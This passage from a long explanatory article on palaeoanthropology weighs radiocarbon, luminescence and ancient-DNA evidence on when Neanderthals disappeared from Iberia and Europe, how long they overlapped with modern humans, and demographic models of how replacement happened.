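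Since the 2013 study, Zilhão's own work has removed another important site, Gruta da Oliveira in central Portugal, from the evidence for late survival. In 2017 he and his colleagues still included its top Mousterian layer. Two laboratories had dated burnt bone from the layer to 31,900 ± 200 and 32,740 ± 420 radiocarbon years, and uranium-series dating of other bones also gave ages of around 37,000 calendar years.

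In *A revised, Last Interglacial chronology for the Middle Palaeolithic sequence of Gruta da Oliveira* (2021), Zilhão, Angelucci and colleagues then dated the flowstone covering the layer and sand grains from the layer itself. The flowstone is at least 67,100 years old, so the tools beneath it must be older. The earlier radiocarbon and uranium dates agreed, but both were too young by about 30,000 years or more. The team thinks the laboratories had not removed all the foreign carbon and that water seeping through the cave had later added uranium to the bones. Both methods can evidently fail on bone from the same wet cave, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

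The older charcoal from Gorham's Cave is harder to dismiss. A burnt scale from a pine cone, found in a hearth in the middle of the cave, dated to 32,280 ± 420 radiocarbon years, or 37,700–35,600 cal BP. A large cone scale from the back of the cave gave almost the same age. But the laboratory cleaned both without the usual alkali wash, and Wood and colleagues doubt that the cleaning was enough.

Zilhão and colleagues reply that charcoal from deeper in the cave had the same treatment and still dated to 51,700 ± 3,300 years. Even if that piece had none of its original carbon-14 left, it could have contained at most 0.16% modern carbon, and the same amount in the scale from the back of the cave would shift its date by only about 700 years. But contamination can vary from one piece to the next. If the scale were 42,000 calendar years old, almost 0.9% modern carbon would be enough to produce its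 date, about five times the maximum for the deeper piece. Redating leftover charcoal with a harsher treatment would be a better test, but neither side had reported doing this by 2017.

A second weakness is that the only retouched tool found with the hearth is a notched piece of quartzite. In his 2021 review, Zilhão is no longer fully confident that the charcoal and the Mousterian tools belong together.

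### Cueva Antón

After their tests, Wood and colleagues named Cueva Antón as the only possible late site left. The river Mula occasionally flooded the cave, leaving thin layers of silt and sand. The Mousterian tools come from a layer of rubble, I-k, on top of these deposits. Juniper charcoal from the silt just below the rubble, cleaned by acid-base-oxidation, dated to 32,390 ± 280 radiocarbon years. Its maximum calibrated age is 37,100 cal BP on IntCal13 and 37,400 on IntCal20, and the tools should be younger because they lay above it.

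If the charcoal were 42,000 years old instead, about 0.8% of its carbon would have to be modern even after this harsh treatment. Three other samples from the same group of layers gave similar ages, and all four are in the right order from bottom to top. Only five of 19 charcoal samples survived the cleaning, but Zilhão and colleagues report that the survivors were rich in carbon, a sign of good preservation. Wood and colleagues accept the dates.

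Layer I-k yielded only 20 pieces of stone, six of them debris, and Wood and colleagues considered the collection too small and undistinctive to show who had made it. Zilhão's team later fitted several flakes back onto the core they came from. The toolmaker had struck small flakes from all around the core's edge towards the centre, as Mousterian toolmakers did. The layer also contained a flake made by the Levallois method, in which the toolmaker shapes the core beforehand to control the form of the flake. Archaeologists have not found this method in any unmixed Châtelperronian or Aurignacian collection.

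The refitted pieces also make it unlikely that floods washed the tools in from an older site, and the silt below contains no tools that could have moved upwards. Cueva Antón therefore seems to be a real Mousterian site about 37,000 years old. However, it has no human fossils, and its identification as Mousterian depends on a few diagnostic stones.

At La Boja, a rock shelter less than two kilometres away, the earliest Aurignacian is at least 36,500 years old. The date ranges at the two sites overlap. Neither site has Mousterian and Aurignacian tools mixed together or in alternating layers, so Zilhão and colleagues conclude that any period of coexistence in the area was short. They estimate that the Aurignacian replaced the Mousterian between 37,100 and 36,500 years ago.

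Sima de las Palomas, about 60 kilometres from Cueva Antón, has Neanderthal fossils, which Cueva Antón lacks. A burnt animal bone stuck to a Neanderthal jaw dates to between 42,000 and 38,600 cal BP, and more Neanderthal remains lie in the half metre of sediment above it. If the date is right, Neanderthals probably lived there after 40,000 years ago. But dates from burnt bone at Gruta da Oliveira were badly wrong. Zilhão calls the evidence from Palomas inconclusive.

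His case now rests mainly on Cueva Antón and three sites in Portugal, two of them open-air sites beside rivers. At one of these, Cardina in the Côa valley, luminescence dating puts the change from Mousterian to Aurignacian between about 38,400 and 34,000 years ago, each date with an error of around 2,000 years. At the other, Foz do Enxarrique on the Tagus, the base of the sands that contain the tools has two luminescence dates, 38,500 ± 1,600 and 34,800 ± 1,300 years. Other specialists, discussed below, put the end of the Mousterian at both sites before 42,000 years ago. The third site, Caldeirão cave, has four bone dates from its late Mousterian levels, ranging from about 42,000 to 35,800 cal BP.

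### Early modern humans in the south

The idea of an Ebro frontier would also be wrong if modern humans had reached southern Iberia well before 37,000 years ago, and two sites may contain evidence that they did.

Bajondillo is a rock shelter in Torremolinos, on the coast of Málaga. In 2019 Miguel Cortés-Sánchez and colleagues attributed tools from its layer 13 to the Aurignacian and dated the layer to between 45,000 and 43,000 cal BP. That would make the Aurignacian at least as old there as in France. In published replies, other archaeologists objected that the tools lacked the typical features of the earliest Aurignacian phases, or that the collection mixed pieces from older and younger occupations. If the layer is mixed, the Aurignacian pieces may differ in age from the dated material, even if the dates are accurate. *Earliest Known Use of Marine Resources by Neanderthals* reports that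 excavators removed only 5.6 cubic metres of sediment when they first uncovered the site's top 17 layers, so the sample from any one layer is small.

Lapa do Picareiro in central Portugal has the better evidence. Haws, Benedetti and colleagues (2020), in *The early Aurignacian dispersal of modern humans into westernmost Eurasia*, found small bladelets there and the thick, ridged cores that Aurignacian toolmakers struck them from. Ultrafiltered collagen from butchered bones below most of these pieces dated to between 41,900 and 41,100 cal BP, and collagen from bones above them to between 39,400 and 38,100 cal BP. They concluded that modern humans were at the cave sometime between 41,100 and 38,100 years ago. The Mousterian there had ended by 42,500 years ago, so the cave shows no overlap between Neanderthals and modern humans.

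Critics accept that the tools are Aurignacian but question whether the early dates apply to them. According to *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*, those dates come from below the layer with the finds or from its lower edge. Zilhão assigns the tools to the Evolved Aurignacian and lists only the dates from the upper part of the deposit, between about 39,500 and 35,600 cal BP. But three of the five bones he lists from the layer with the tools are more than 37,800 years old even at the young end of their date ranges. If those bones belong with the tools, modern humans reached central Portugal before the Neanderthals of Cueva Antón disappeared.

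The site is still hard to reconcile with the wider evidence. *Reconstruction of human dispersal during Aurignacian on pan-European scale* describes it as "highly debated", and in that study's simulation modern humans reach the area only around 37,000 years ago. Haws and colleagues suggest that a site so far from others of its age could belong to a small group of pioneers.

Haws and colleagues also considered whether the two populations had been neighbours, since Gruta da Oliveira is only 4.2 kilometres away and seemed at the time to have had Neanderthals as late as about 37,000 years ago. They warned that if its dates were wrong, Portugal would have no Neanderthal site younger than about 42,000 years. A year later, redating removed the evidence for Neanderthals at Oliveira that late. Haws and colleagues place the last Mousterian at Cardina and Foz do Enxarrique between about 45,000 and 42,000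 years ago, while Zilhão argues for a later date at both.

A later layer at Picareiro, dated to between 38,600 and 36,400 cal BP, contains only simple flakes of quartz and quartzite. Haws and colleagues attribute it to modern humans because of its age and position, but note that archaeologists often label such flakes Mousterian. Some supposed late Neanderthal sites with small collections of tools could therefore be camps where modern humans made quick tools from local stone. This is less likely at Cueva Antón because of its Levallois flake.

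### Volcanic ash as a clock

Many of these disputes would be easier to settle if the sites contained a datable layer of volcanic ash. Ash from a large eruption settles over a huge area within weeks, so it marks almost the same moment wherever it is found. The chemistry of volcanic glass differs between eruptions, so specialists can trace grains in a cave to their source. If the layers are undisturbed, everything below the ash is older than the eruption, even if radiocarbon dating gives a younger age.

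The most useful marker for dating the last Neanderthals is the Campanian Ignimbrite ash, which is about 39,850 years old. At Grotta del Cavallo, the ash lies above the Uluzzian, which lies above the Mousterian. If those layers are intact, the Mousterian there must have ended before the eruption, even if contamination has distorted the radiocarbon dates of bones or shells. A Mousterian layer above intact ash would be strong evidence of late survival.

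The ash fell on Italy and south-eastern Europe but not on Iberia, so archaeologists can't use it to test the claims for Gibraltar, Murcia or Portugal. They have to rely on flowstone and luminescence dating for an independent check. At Cueva Antón, the layer with the tools was unsuitable for luminescence dating because it is thin and stony, and water from a modern reservoir has flooded it.

### Byzovaya

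Byzovaya is an open-air site in the foothills of the northern Urals, close to the Arctic Circle. In 2011 Ludovic Slimak and colleagues identified its stone tools as Mousterian and dated them to between 34,000 and 31,000 years ago. As at several Iberian sites with claims of late Neanderthals, no human fossils are known from Byzovaya. Modern humans were already living elsewhere in Russia at about that time, as the graves at Sungir show, and the tools alone are weak evidence for a Neanderthal population so far from any other known from the period.

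### What one late site would change

In 2025, specialists still had not agreed on when Neanderthals disappeared from Iberia. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*, published that year, calls the exact timing uncertain. Some accounts still use a late date for the south. For example, *First modern human settlement recorded in the Iberian hinterland occurred during Heinrich Stadial 2* places the Aurignacian's arrival in the far south-west around 36,500 years ago, probably around when the last Neanderthals disappeared.

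Neanderthals could have survived until about 37,000 years ago, but the case depends heavily on Cueva Antón. In 2021 Zilhão and colleagues wrote that intact cave deposits securely dated to between 42,000 and 37,000 years ago "remain elusive" in southern and western Iberia. They suggest that erosion destroyed some of these deposits, or that people left the forested hills for river plains and coasts. Haws and colleagues think most of the region was already nearly empty. Survival at Gibraltar until 32,000 years ago looks unlikely on any reading of the evidence.

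A single accepted late site would lengthen the overlap for Europe as a whole, because that overlap ends with the last Neanderthals anywhere on the continent. In the table, it begins with the oldest directly dated modern human at Bacho Kiro, between 45,930 and 44,420 cal BP.

| Latest Neanderthal site accepted | End date (years ago) | Continental overlap in years |
|---|---|---|
| None after the usual end date | 40,000 | 4,400–5,900 |
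| Cueva Antón | 37,000 | 7,400–8,900 |
| Gorham's Cave, 2006 claim | 32,000 | 12,400–13,900 |
| Byzovaya | 34,000–31,000 | 10,400–14,900 |

Accepting the claim for Cueva Antón would add 3,000 years to the overlap in Europe, but no known contact between Neanderthals and modern humans. It would not change the date when Neanderthals disappeared from France, Belgium or Italy. In Murcia, the two populations may have overlapped only briefly or not at all. If the early dates for Picareiro are also right, modern humans lived in Portugal for 1,000 to 4,000 years while Neanderthals survived in Murcia, but the two caves are roughly 600 kilometres apart.

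## What ancient DNA says about the timing of contact

DNA can show that Neanderthals and modern humans met, whereas dates and tools can only place them in the same region. People of mixed descent carry Neanderthal segments in their chromosomes, and the length of those segments shows roughly how long ago the mixing took place. Most of the interbreeding dates to between about 50,000 and 43,000 years ago and probably happened outside Europe. Later mixing in Europe has been found only in the genomes of modern humans, not in those of late Neanderthals.

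### How segment length dates interbreeding

A child with one Neanderthal and one modern human parent inherits a set of chromosomes from each. When that child produces eggs or sperm, the two copies of each chromosome swap pieces, so the next generation inherits chromosomes that are part Neanderthal and part modern human. Further swaps shorten the Neanderthal segments in every generation.

Geneticists measure segments in centimorgans (cM), a unit based on how often these swaps occur. In a stretch of one centimorgan, a swap happens about once in a hundred generations. The chance that a stretch of *L* centimorgans survives *t* generations uncut is therefore about e^(−*tL*/100), and the average length of the surviving segments is

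mean length = 100/*t* centimorgans.

The average Neanderthal segment is 20 centimorgans long five generations after the mixing and about 1.4 after 70 generations, or about 2,000 years. Very long segments are the clearest sign of a recent Neanderthal ancestor. After five generations, 61% of the segments are longer than 10 centimorgans, compared with fewer than one in a thousand after 70.

Ancient genomes give more precise dates for the mixing than the genomes of living people do. If the mixing happened 47,000 years ago, about 1,600 generations have passed, and the average Neanderthal segment in people today is about 0.06 centimorgans long. A 10% error in the number of generations then shifts the date by about 4,700 years. For someone who lived 80 generations after the mixing, the same percentage error is only 230 years.

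*The Date of Interbreeding between Neandertals and Modern Humans*, an early study based on the DNA of living people, could date the mixing only to between 86,000 and 37,000 years ago. Some researchers had suggested that non-Africans resemble Neanderthals genetically because of old divisions within the African population, without any interbreeding. Even this wide range was too recent for that to be the whole explanation.

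### The main episode

Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024), in *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, analysed DNA from people who lived soon after modern humans and Neanderthals mixed. Six were from Ranis in Germany, and one was a woman whose skull was found at Zlatý kůň in Czechia, about 230 kilometres away. Radiocarbon dating had failed on the skull, probably because animal glue had contaminated it, but DNA showed that the woman was a fifth- or sixth-degree relative of two of the Ranis people. She therefore probably lived about three generations, and at most 15, before or after the best-preserved Ranis individual.

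The team tested whether the Neanderthal DNA in these genomes came from one episode or two. After a single episode, the number of segments falls with length along one exponential curve. A later episode would add a second group of longer segments. A single episode fitted better, and the different methods placed it 56 to 98 generations before these people lived. The best-preserved Ranis individual has a radiocarbon date of 46,580 to 43,400 cal BP. At 29 years per generation, the limits for the mixing are

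43,400 + 56 × 29 = 45,024 and 46,580 + 98 × 29 = 49,422,

or about 49,000 to 45,000 years ago. A model in which the mixing continued over several generations fitted the data even better and placed it about 80 generations back.

The Ranis and Zlatý kůň people have no known descendants, so their Neanderthal DNA could have come from a different episode of interbreeding than everyone else's. To check, Sümer and colleagues compared it with the Neanderthal segments of hundreds of ancient and living people. The segments had the same locations and endpoints in the genome more often than separate episodes would explain. All non-Africans sequenced so far therefore seem to have inherited Neanderthal DNA from one main episode.

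In *Neanderthal ancestry through time* (2024), Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues reached a similar date using more than 300 genomes. Of these, 59 came from people who lived between 45,000 and 2,000 years ago, according to the Max Planck Society's *New timeline for Neandertal gene flow event*. The team catalogued the Neanderthal segments in each genome and traced which ones people shared across times and places. They attribute the vast majority of these segments to a single long period of mixing between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago.

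The 7,000-year gap between those dates is less certain than the average date. Iasi, Ringbauer and Peter (2021), in *An Extended Admixture Pulse Model Reveals the Limitations to Human–Neandertal Introgression Dating*, simulated mixing that lasted for different lengths of time. They could usually recover the average date, but they could recover the duration only if the mixing was very recent and they knew exactly how often swaps occur along each chromosome. Ancient genomes reduce the problem because the mixing was fairly recent when those people lived, but it still isn't safe to conclude that the two populations had children together throughout the 7,000 years.

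### Where the mixing took place

The main episode of interbreeding affected the ancestors of everyone outside Africa, including people in East Asia, so those ancestors must still have formed a connected population at the time, probably not in western Europe. *A genome sequence from a modern human skull over 45,000 years old*, an earlier study of the woman from Zlatý kůň, places the mixing "probably in the Middle East". It dates the mixing to between 60,000 and 50,000 years ago, earlier than the two estimates from 2024.

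Differences among Neanderthals also suggest that the mixing happened outside north-western Europe. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues compared the Neanderthal DNA in modern humans with the genomes of two late Neanderthals, one from Vindija in Croatia and one from Goyet in Belgium. The segments in present-day people are slightly closer to the Vindija genome, but the difference is significant only when the team pools all the living people in its sample. This doesn't show that the mixing took place in Croatia, because the five high-quality Neanderthal genomes come from Croatia, Belgium and the Altai, and none comes from the Middle East.

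Neanderthals mixed with a population of modern humans from 50,500 to 43,500 years ago, and that population later spread across much of the world. Most of the mixing may have ended before modern humans settled western Europe, so these dates can't be used to estimate the overlap in France, Belgium or Spain.

The date also affects the interpretation of the child's tooth from Grotte Mandrin. Sümer and colleagues conclude that any modern human remains outside Africa older than about 50,000 years belonged to populations that did not take part in this shared mixing with Neanderthals. If the tooth is modern human and 54,000 years old, the child's group had either left Africa separately from the ancestors of later non-Africans or split from them earlier.

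### Later contact in Europe

DNA also provides direct evidence of interbreeding after the main episode. Qiaomei Fu and colleagues found it in 2015 in Oase 1, a modern human from Peştera cu Oase in Romania, and Mateja Hajdinjak and colleagues found it in 2021 in people from Bacho Kiro in Bulgaria. The table lists the sites with genomes from modern humans older than about 40,000 years. The ages and generations come from Sümer and colleagues, with generations counted back from each person's lifetime.

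| Genomes | Approximate age (years) | Further mixing after the main episode |
|---|---|---|
| Zlatý kůň and Ranis | 45,000 | none found |
| Ust'-Ishim, Siberia | 44,000 | 30–50 generations earlier |
| Bacho Kiro, Bulgaria | 44,000 | probably within 10–20 generations |
| Oase 1, Romania | 40,000 | probably within 10–20 generations |
| Tianyuan, China | 40,000 | none found |

Bossoms Mesa and colleagues give a shorter interval of 4 to 10 generations, or about 120 to 290 years, for Oase 1 and the Bacho Kiro people. The two estimates are compatible if the longer one is an upper limit. By either estimate, these people had a Neanderthal ancestor less than 600 years before they lived.

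The ancestor may not have lived near the cave, because a family could have travelled far in that time. South-eastern Europe is still the most likely area, since Neanderthals had lived there and two sites in neighbouring countries show the same pattern. The Bacho Kiro people lived about 4,000 years before Oase 1. If his date is right, modern humans in or near the region had children with Neanderthals at least twice, about that far apart.

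This is strong evidence, whoever made which tools, that Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped in the lower Danube area for thousands of years. However, it depends on the age of Oase 1. If contamination has made him seem 2,000 years too young, the two occasions would be only about 2,000 years apart. Neanderthals could also have left the area and returned in between.

The Ranis group lived in Europe while Neanderthals were still there, but had no Neanderthal ancestors from after the main episode of interbreeding. Sümer and colleagues suggest that the group was small, hadn't been in Europe long, or met fewer Neanderthals on its route. They estimate its effective size, roughly the number of breeding adults, at about 300. The group left no known descendants, and most of the other populations in the table left few or none, so the DNA of living people can't show how common later mixing was.

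### Looking for modern human ancestors of Neanderthals

If the two populations had children together, some Neanderthals might also have had modern human ancestors. In 2018 Hajdinjak and colleagues looked for recent modern human DNA in late Neanderthals and found none. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues repeated the search in ten late Neanderthals, mostly from Belgium and France, who lived between about 49,800 and 40,000 years ago. Four had segments that might be modern human, but the longest was only 0.41 centimorgans.

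The team reasoned that these Neanderthals lived at most 500 generations after the first possible contact, so mixing should have left several segments of modern human DNA longer than 1 centimorgan. After 500 generations, the average segment is 0.2 centimorgans long and 0.7% are longer than 1 centimorgan. A person's two sets of chromosomes together span about 7,000 centimorgans. If 2% of that came from modern humans, it would consist of about 700 segments, about five of them longer than 1 centimorgan.

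The test is therefore good at detecting a substantial contribution, even an old one. With only 0.2% modern human DNA from 500 generations back, probably no segment would exceed the length limit. Contact within the last 70 generations is easier to detect, because about half the segments would exceed it. A similar method can detect foreign DNA in Neanderthals, since *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* finds segments from Denisovans, another extinct human population, in two Neanderthals from Siberia.

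The ten include AR-30, a Neanderthal who lived about 42,000 years ago and comes from the same layer at Arcy-sur-Cure as the infant's hip bone. As of 2023, nobody had tested Arcy's Neanderthals for modern human ancestry. AR-30 has since been tested, and she shows no sign of it. That makes a mixed community at Arcy a little less likely, but one person isn't enough to rule it out.

Geneticists now have nuclear DNA (DNA from the cell nucleus, inherited from both parents) from 16 Neanderthals less than 50,000 years old. None has a recent modern human ancestor. Of the 13 modern humans from Eurasia before 40,000 years ago whose DNA has been studied, 4 had a Neanderthal ancestor 4 to 10 generations back. If such ancestry had been equally common in both populations, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

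Even that figure overstates the evidence, because it is calculated as if every individual were independent. Most of the four modern humans come from a single cave, and many of the Neanderthals come from one part of Belgium, where modern humans may not have arrived until the Neanderthals had gone. Even in a random sample of 16 late Neanderthals, finding none with recent modern human ancestry would be compatible with up to 17% of late Neanderthals having it.

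If the difference is real, it could have several causes. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues point out that modern humans mixed with Neanderthals early in their expansion, so all their later descendants inherited the DNA. Neanderthals were spread over a large area, so mixing would have affected only local groups. Children of mixed parentage may also have grown up mainly among modern humans, or had different chances of surviving and reproducing.

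In the BBC Science Focus article *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*, the palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer suggests that Neanderthal groups were losing fertile members to modern human groups, which could have contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance. The genomes fit this explanation and the others equally well, and they can't show how many people changed groups.

### Thorin and a lineage of uncertain age

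The late Neanderthals were not a uniform population. In 2024 Slimak and colleagues described the DNA of Thorin, a Neanderthal from Grotte Mandrin, and concluded that his lineage had long been isolated from others. They first had to reconcile his direct dating, which puts him between 53,000 and 48,000 cal BP, with his DNA, which looks about twice as old.

This kind of genetic dating relies on mutations, which build up in a lineage at a roughly steady rate. Someone who died 100,000 years ago should therefore have fewer of them than someone who died 50,000 years ago. Thorin's mitochondrial DNA has few mutations, like that of much older Neanderthals. Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, estimate an average age of around 100,000 years for his branch of the family tree. They can't tell whether Thorin lived that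 long ago or whether mutations in his lineage built up at an unusual rate.

A tooth from Couvin in Belgium presents the same puzzle. Its mitochondrial DNA belongs to Thorin's lineage, and animal bones from its layer date to between 49,660 and 44,170 cal BP. When Bossoms Mesa and colleagues leave out the radiocarbon dates, they estimate that both individuals are more than 100,000 years old. Including those dates lowers the estimates to about 69,000 years for Couvin and 49,000 for Thorin, give or take almost 20,000 years.

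An unusual mutation rate would explain both cases, whereas two separate dating errors would be a coincidence. But radiocarbon errors are easy to make near the limit of the method. By the formula for radiocarbon age, contamination with 0.2% modern carbon would make a bone of any greater age appear about 50,000 radiocarbon years old. At Couvin, Bossoms Mesa and colleagues think the tooth is unlikely to have come from an older deposit, which supports the younger age.

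If the younger ages are right, an old maternal lineage survived alongside the more common one in both southern France and Belgium. AR-30 may be further evidence of this diversity. Her population appears to have split from Vindija's about 131,000 years ago (range 195,000 to 82,000), much earlier than the Belgian Neanderthals' did. She may have had ancestors from an older lineage, but her DNA is too incomplete to confirm it.

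### A decline between 45,000 and 42,000 years ago

Fotiadou and colleagues also used mitochondrial DNA to estimate how the size of the Neanderthal population changed. They added ten new sequences from Belgium, France, Germany and Serbia to 49 published ones. Twenty of the 22 late Neanderthals belong to a single maternal lineage, which began to branch out about 65,000 years ago. Around that time, archaeological sites were concentrated in south-western France. The team concludes that a group there survived a severe cold period and that its descendants spread across Europe.

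The estimate of population size is based on how recently people shared a female ancestor. If a population has *N* mothers in each generation, two maternal lines have about a 1 in *N* chance of sharing a mother one generation back. Going back in time, lines therefore merge sooner in a small population than in a large one. A computer model works backwards through the family tree and estimates the population size in each period from the rate at which lines merge. For the late Neanderthals, it shows a rapid decline from about 44,500 years ago to a minimum about 42,000 years ago.

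The result is indirect evidence of population size, because mitochondrial DNA behaves as a single gene and chance affects the history of any one gene. If researchers sample several people from one community, the female ancestors those people share can also make it look as if the whole population declined. However, the sequences from Goyet are about as varied as those of all the late Neanderthals in the main lineage, which counts against this explanation. The dates of the decline also depend on radiocarbon dates for some of the bones. The team rejected several Goyet dates because contamination had made them too young. If other dates are also too young, the decline began earlier.

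At face value, the decline began at about the time modern humans were at Bacho Kiro and Ranis, and reached its lowest point just as they were settling western Europe. This timing does not prove that modern humans caused the decline, because earlier Neanderthal groups had also vanished from large areas long before modern humans reached those two sites. In Live Science's *Major disruption in Neanderthal history*, the population geneticist Fernando Villanea said that Neanderthals often died out locally and that other groups later recolonised the same places. Gaps such as the one in Cantabria may therefore have been a normal part of Neanderthal history.

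### Healthy genomes in a shrinking population?

A study by Bossoms Mesa and colleagues, published three months later, seems at first to contradict this picture. Its abstract reports 27 Neanderthals from Belgium and France. Nature Asia's summary more cautiously describes 27 remains from at least 11 individuals, because several bones belong to the same person. Among the remains it could compare, the team found no third-degree relatives, such as first cousins, or closer ones.

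That result concerns kinship between people at the sites. Evidence on whether their parents were related comes from one high-quality genome, that of a woman from Goyet who lived about 45,000 years ago. When parents share an ancestor, their child can inherit the same segment from both. These segments average 50/*g* centimorgans, where *g* is the number of generations from the ancestor to the child, or about 17 centimorgans if the parents are first cousins. Two Neanderthals from the Altai have many matching segments longer than 10 centimorgans. The Goyet woman has no excess of them, so her parents were probably not close relatives.

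The study also looked for a build-up of harmful mutations, which some researchers have proposed as a cause of the extinction. Three measures showed no significant difference between early and late Neanderthals, though on two of them the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance was below 10%, not far above the usual 5% threshold. With so few good genomes, the tests could have missed a small change, so they are better evidence against a severe genetic collapse than against a slight deterioration.

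The two studies interpret late Neanderthal society differently. Cosimo Posth, senior author on the mitochondrial study, told Live Science that late Neanderthal groups were poorly connected and therefore more inbred. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues conclude that groups in north-western Europe were larger or better connected than those in the Altai. The second study has better evidence on inbreeding, because mitochondrial DNA can't show whether someone's parents were related. But that evidence comes from one woman, who can't represent every group in Europe.

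The Goyet genome is compatible with the evidence for a decline, mainly because of timing. If the woman lived 45,000 years ago, she died before the decline began. Fotiadou and colleagues cite an earlier study's date of 43,000 to 42,000 cal BP for one of her bones, which would put her in the middle of it. Even then, her genome might show little effect, because 50 generations at a population of 1,000 breeding adults would have raised the share of matching segments by only about 2.5 percentage points. Estimates of that share in her genome range from 6.6% to 22.3%, depending on the allowance for sequencing errors.

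Benjamin Peter, who worked on the study, told BBC Science Focus that the population in Belgium and France "does not seem to be dying out". That may have been true when these people lived, but a population can collapse within a few centuries through hunger, cold or competition, too quickly for harmful mutations to accumulate.

Comparing Neanderthals with early modern humans gives another reason not to treat inbreeding as the main cause. Sümer and colleagues found that long matching segments make up 5.2% of the best Ranis genome and 7.2% of the Zlatý kůň genome. The figure for the Vindija Neanderthal is 7.0%. Some of the first modern humans in Europe were thus about as inbred as a late Neanderthal, and they also left no known descendants.

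Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son, complicate the idea of a single surviving group. Those of two Belgian Neanderthals, from Fonds-de-Forêt and Trou Magrite, are most similar to ones from Chagyrskaya Cave in Siberia. The replacement 65,000 years ago may have been nearly complete in the maternal line but less so in the rest of the genome. Fotiadou and colleagues accept that only more nuclear genomes can show how extensive the replacement was.

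### Why DNA can't date the last survivor

Genetic ages are too imprecise to show when Neanderthals disappeared. The Goyet woman's missing mutations suggest that she lived about 46,000 years ago, but the middle half of the estimates from her individual chromosomes ranges from about 64,000 to 34,000 years ago. Estimates of population size can't extend beyond the youngest people sampled, so a minimum 42,000 years ago could have come before either a final disappearance or a small recovery.

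Recent Neanderthal ancestry in a modern human shows that Neanderthals were still alive shortly before that person lived. Oase 1 lived between 41,000 and 39,000 cal BP. If he had a Neanderthal ancestor 4 to 10 generations earlier, that ancestor lived between about 41,300 and 39,100 years ago, or earlier if his radiocarbon date is too young. Neanderthals who survived longer without having children with modern humans would have left no trace in such genomes. The DNA therefore can't be used to test the claim for Cueva Antón, which has no human fossils.

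## Simulations of how long replacement took

Simulations estimate how quickly modern humans could have replaced the Neanderthals under given assumptions about births, deaths and movement. Published results range from about 1,000 to as many as 30,000 years. Most of the spread comes from differences in these assumptions, so the models can show which durations are plausible but not how long the replacement took.

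### The growth advantage a replacement needs

Suppose modern humans start as 1% of a region's people and end as 99%. At first there is one modern human for every 99 Neanderthals, and at the end there are 99 for every Neanderthal, so the ratio has grown 9,801-fold. If modern humans grow faster by a constant rate *s* per year, the ratio multiplies by e^(*st*) in *t* years. The advantage they need is therefore

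*s* = ln(9801)/*t* = 9.19/*t*.

| Time from 1% to 99% | Advantage per year | Advantage per generation of 28 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.92% | 29% |
| 3,000 years | 0.31% | 9% |
| 5,000 years | 0.18% | 5% |
| 10,000 years | 0.09% | 3% |

Replacement within 3,000 years requires only a modest reproductive advantage. If Neanderthal women each raised two children to adulthood, just enough to keep their numbers steady, modern human women would have to raise about 2.18. That is one more child for every five or six women, a difference that would be very hard to detect from bones or tools.

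Over those 3,000 years, modern humans would make up less than 10% of the population for almost the first 800 years, and Neanderthals would make up less than 10% for the last 800. With few finds, archaeologists might detect little more than the 1,400 years in between. Djakovic and colleagues' lowest estimate of the overlap in France and northern Spain is also 1,400 years, but the replacement there could have taken twice as long.

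In 1989 the archaeologist Ezra Zubrow used a demographic model to show that a small difference in mortality could bring the Neanderthals to extinction within about 1,000 years. The formula gives a similar result if the two populations start equal in size. To go from 50% to 99% of the combined population in 1,000 years, modern humans would need an advantage of 0.46% a year, which is the difference between 3 and about 3.5 deaths a year per hundred people. Starting from 1%, they would need twice that advantage.

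### Replacement without an advantage

Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman argued in 2017 that modern humans needed no advantage over Neanderthals to replace them, as long as more modern humans kept migrating into Europe. In a simplified example, Europe has 100 territories with one band in each. When a band dies out, each remaining band is equally likely to take over its land. Modern humans start with one territory, so they have a 1% chance of eventually holding all 100. If they fail, new migrants can try again, but Neanderthals can't return once they have died out. After 300 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 95%.

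In this example, each territory changes hands an average of 99 times during a successful takeover. If a territory changes hands every 30 years, the takeover lasts about 3,000 years. If it changes hands once a century, the takeover lasts almost 10,000 years. Doubling the number of territories roughly doubles the time. A replacement lasting 3,000 years could therefore result from a 9% advantage per generation or from chance alone.

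Interbreeding could have made replacement slower still. Andrea Amadei, Giulia Lin and Simone Fattorini modelled small waves of modern humans joining Neanderthal populations and having children with them. According to The Debrief, they concluded that this could have replaced almost all the Neanderthals' genes in 10,000 to 30,000 years. If "almost all" means 99% and the newcomers arrived at a steady rate, they would have made up 0.4% to 1.3% of each generation.

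UNIAN's *Neanderthals Did Not Go Extinct Because of the Climate* cites an estimate by the geneticist Joshua Akey's team of about 2,400 breeding Neanderthals. In a population that size, those percentages amount to only 10 to 31 immigrants per generation, which would have been enough. Akey compares modern humans to waves slowly eroding a beach.

Ancient genomes count against this version, at least for north-western Europe. At the rates above, modern humans would have supplied between a third and two-thirds of a Neanderthal group's ancestry after 2,500 years. None of the 16 late Neanderthals with nuclear DNA data shows any recent modern human ancestry, so their groups can't have been absorbing newcomers on that scale.

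### The Cologne model of Iberia

More elaborate simulations include geography and a changing climate. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*, a 2025 study by Yaping Shao and colleagues at the University of Cologne, simulates individual Neanderthals and modern humans in Iberia and southern France between 50,000 and 38,000 years ago.

The team first simulated the climate of one warm phase and one cold phase in detail. They then compared it with the locations of 99 Middle Palaeolithic sites, which they attributed to Neanderthals, and 66 early Aurignacian sites, which they attributed to modern humans. This gave each square of land, 20 kilometres across, a score from 0 to 1 for how well it suited each population. The score times a maximum density gives the number of people the square can support, *K*. A population of size *N* then grows by

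d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*),

where *r* is the growth rate when there is plenty of room. Growth slows as the land fills up and turns into decline if there are more people than it can support. People drift towards better land with space to spare, but also move at random.

The team added a rule that makes *r* negative when a population is so sparse that people live too far apart to find partners. In one of the paper's examples, *r* approaches −0.2% a year as the density nears zero. At that rate a remnant population would take about 350 years to halve, although a small group could die out much sooner by chance.

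Nobody knows how densely Neanderthals lived or how fast they could multiply, so the team tested three scenarios. They ran each 1,000 times, varying all the inputs by 10%.

| Scenario | Maximum density (people per 100 km²) | Maximum growth per year | Neanderthals in the simulation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
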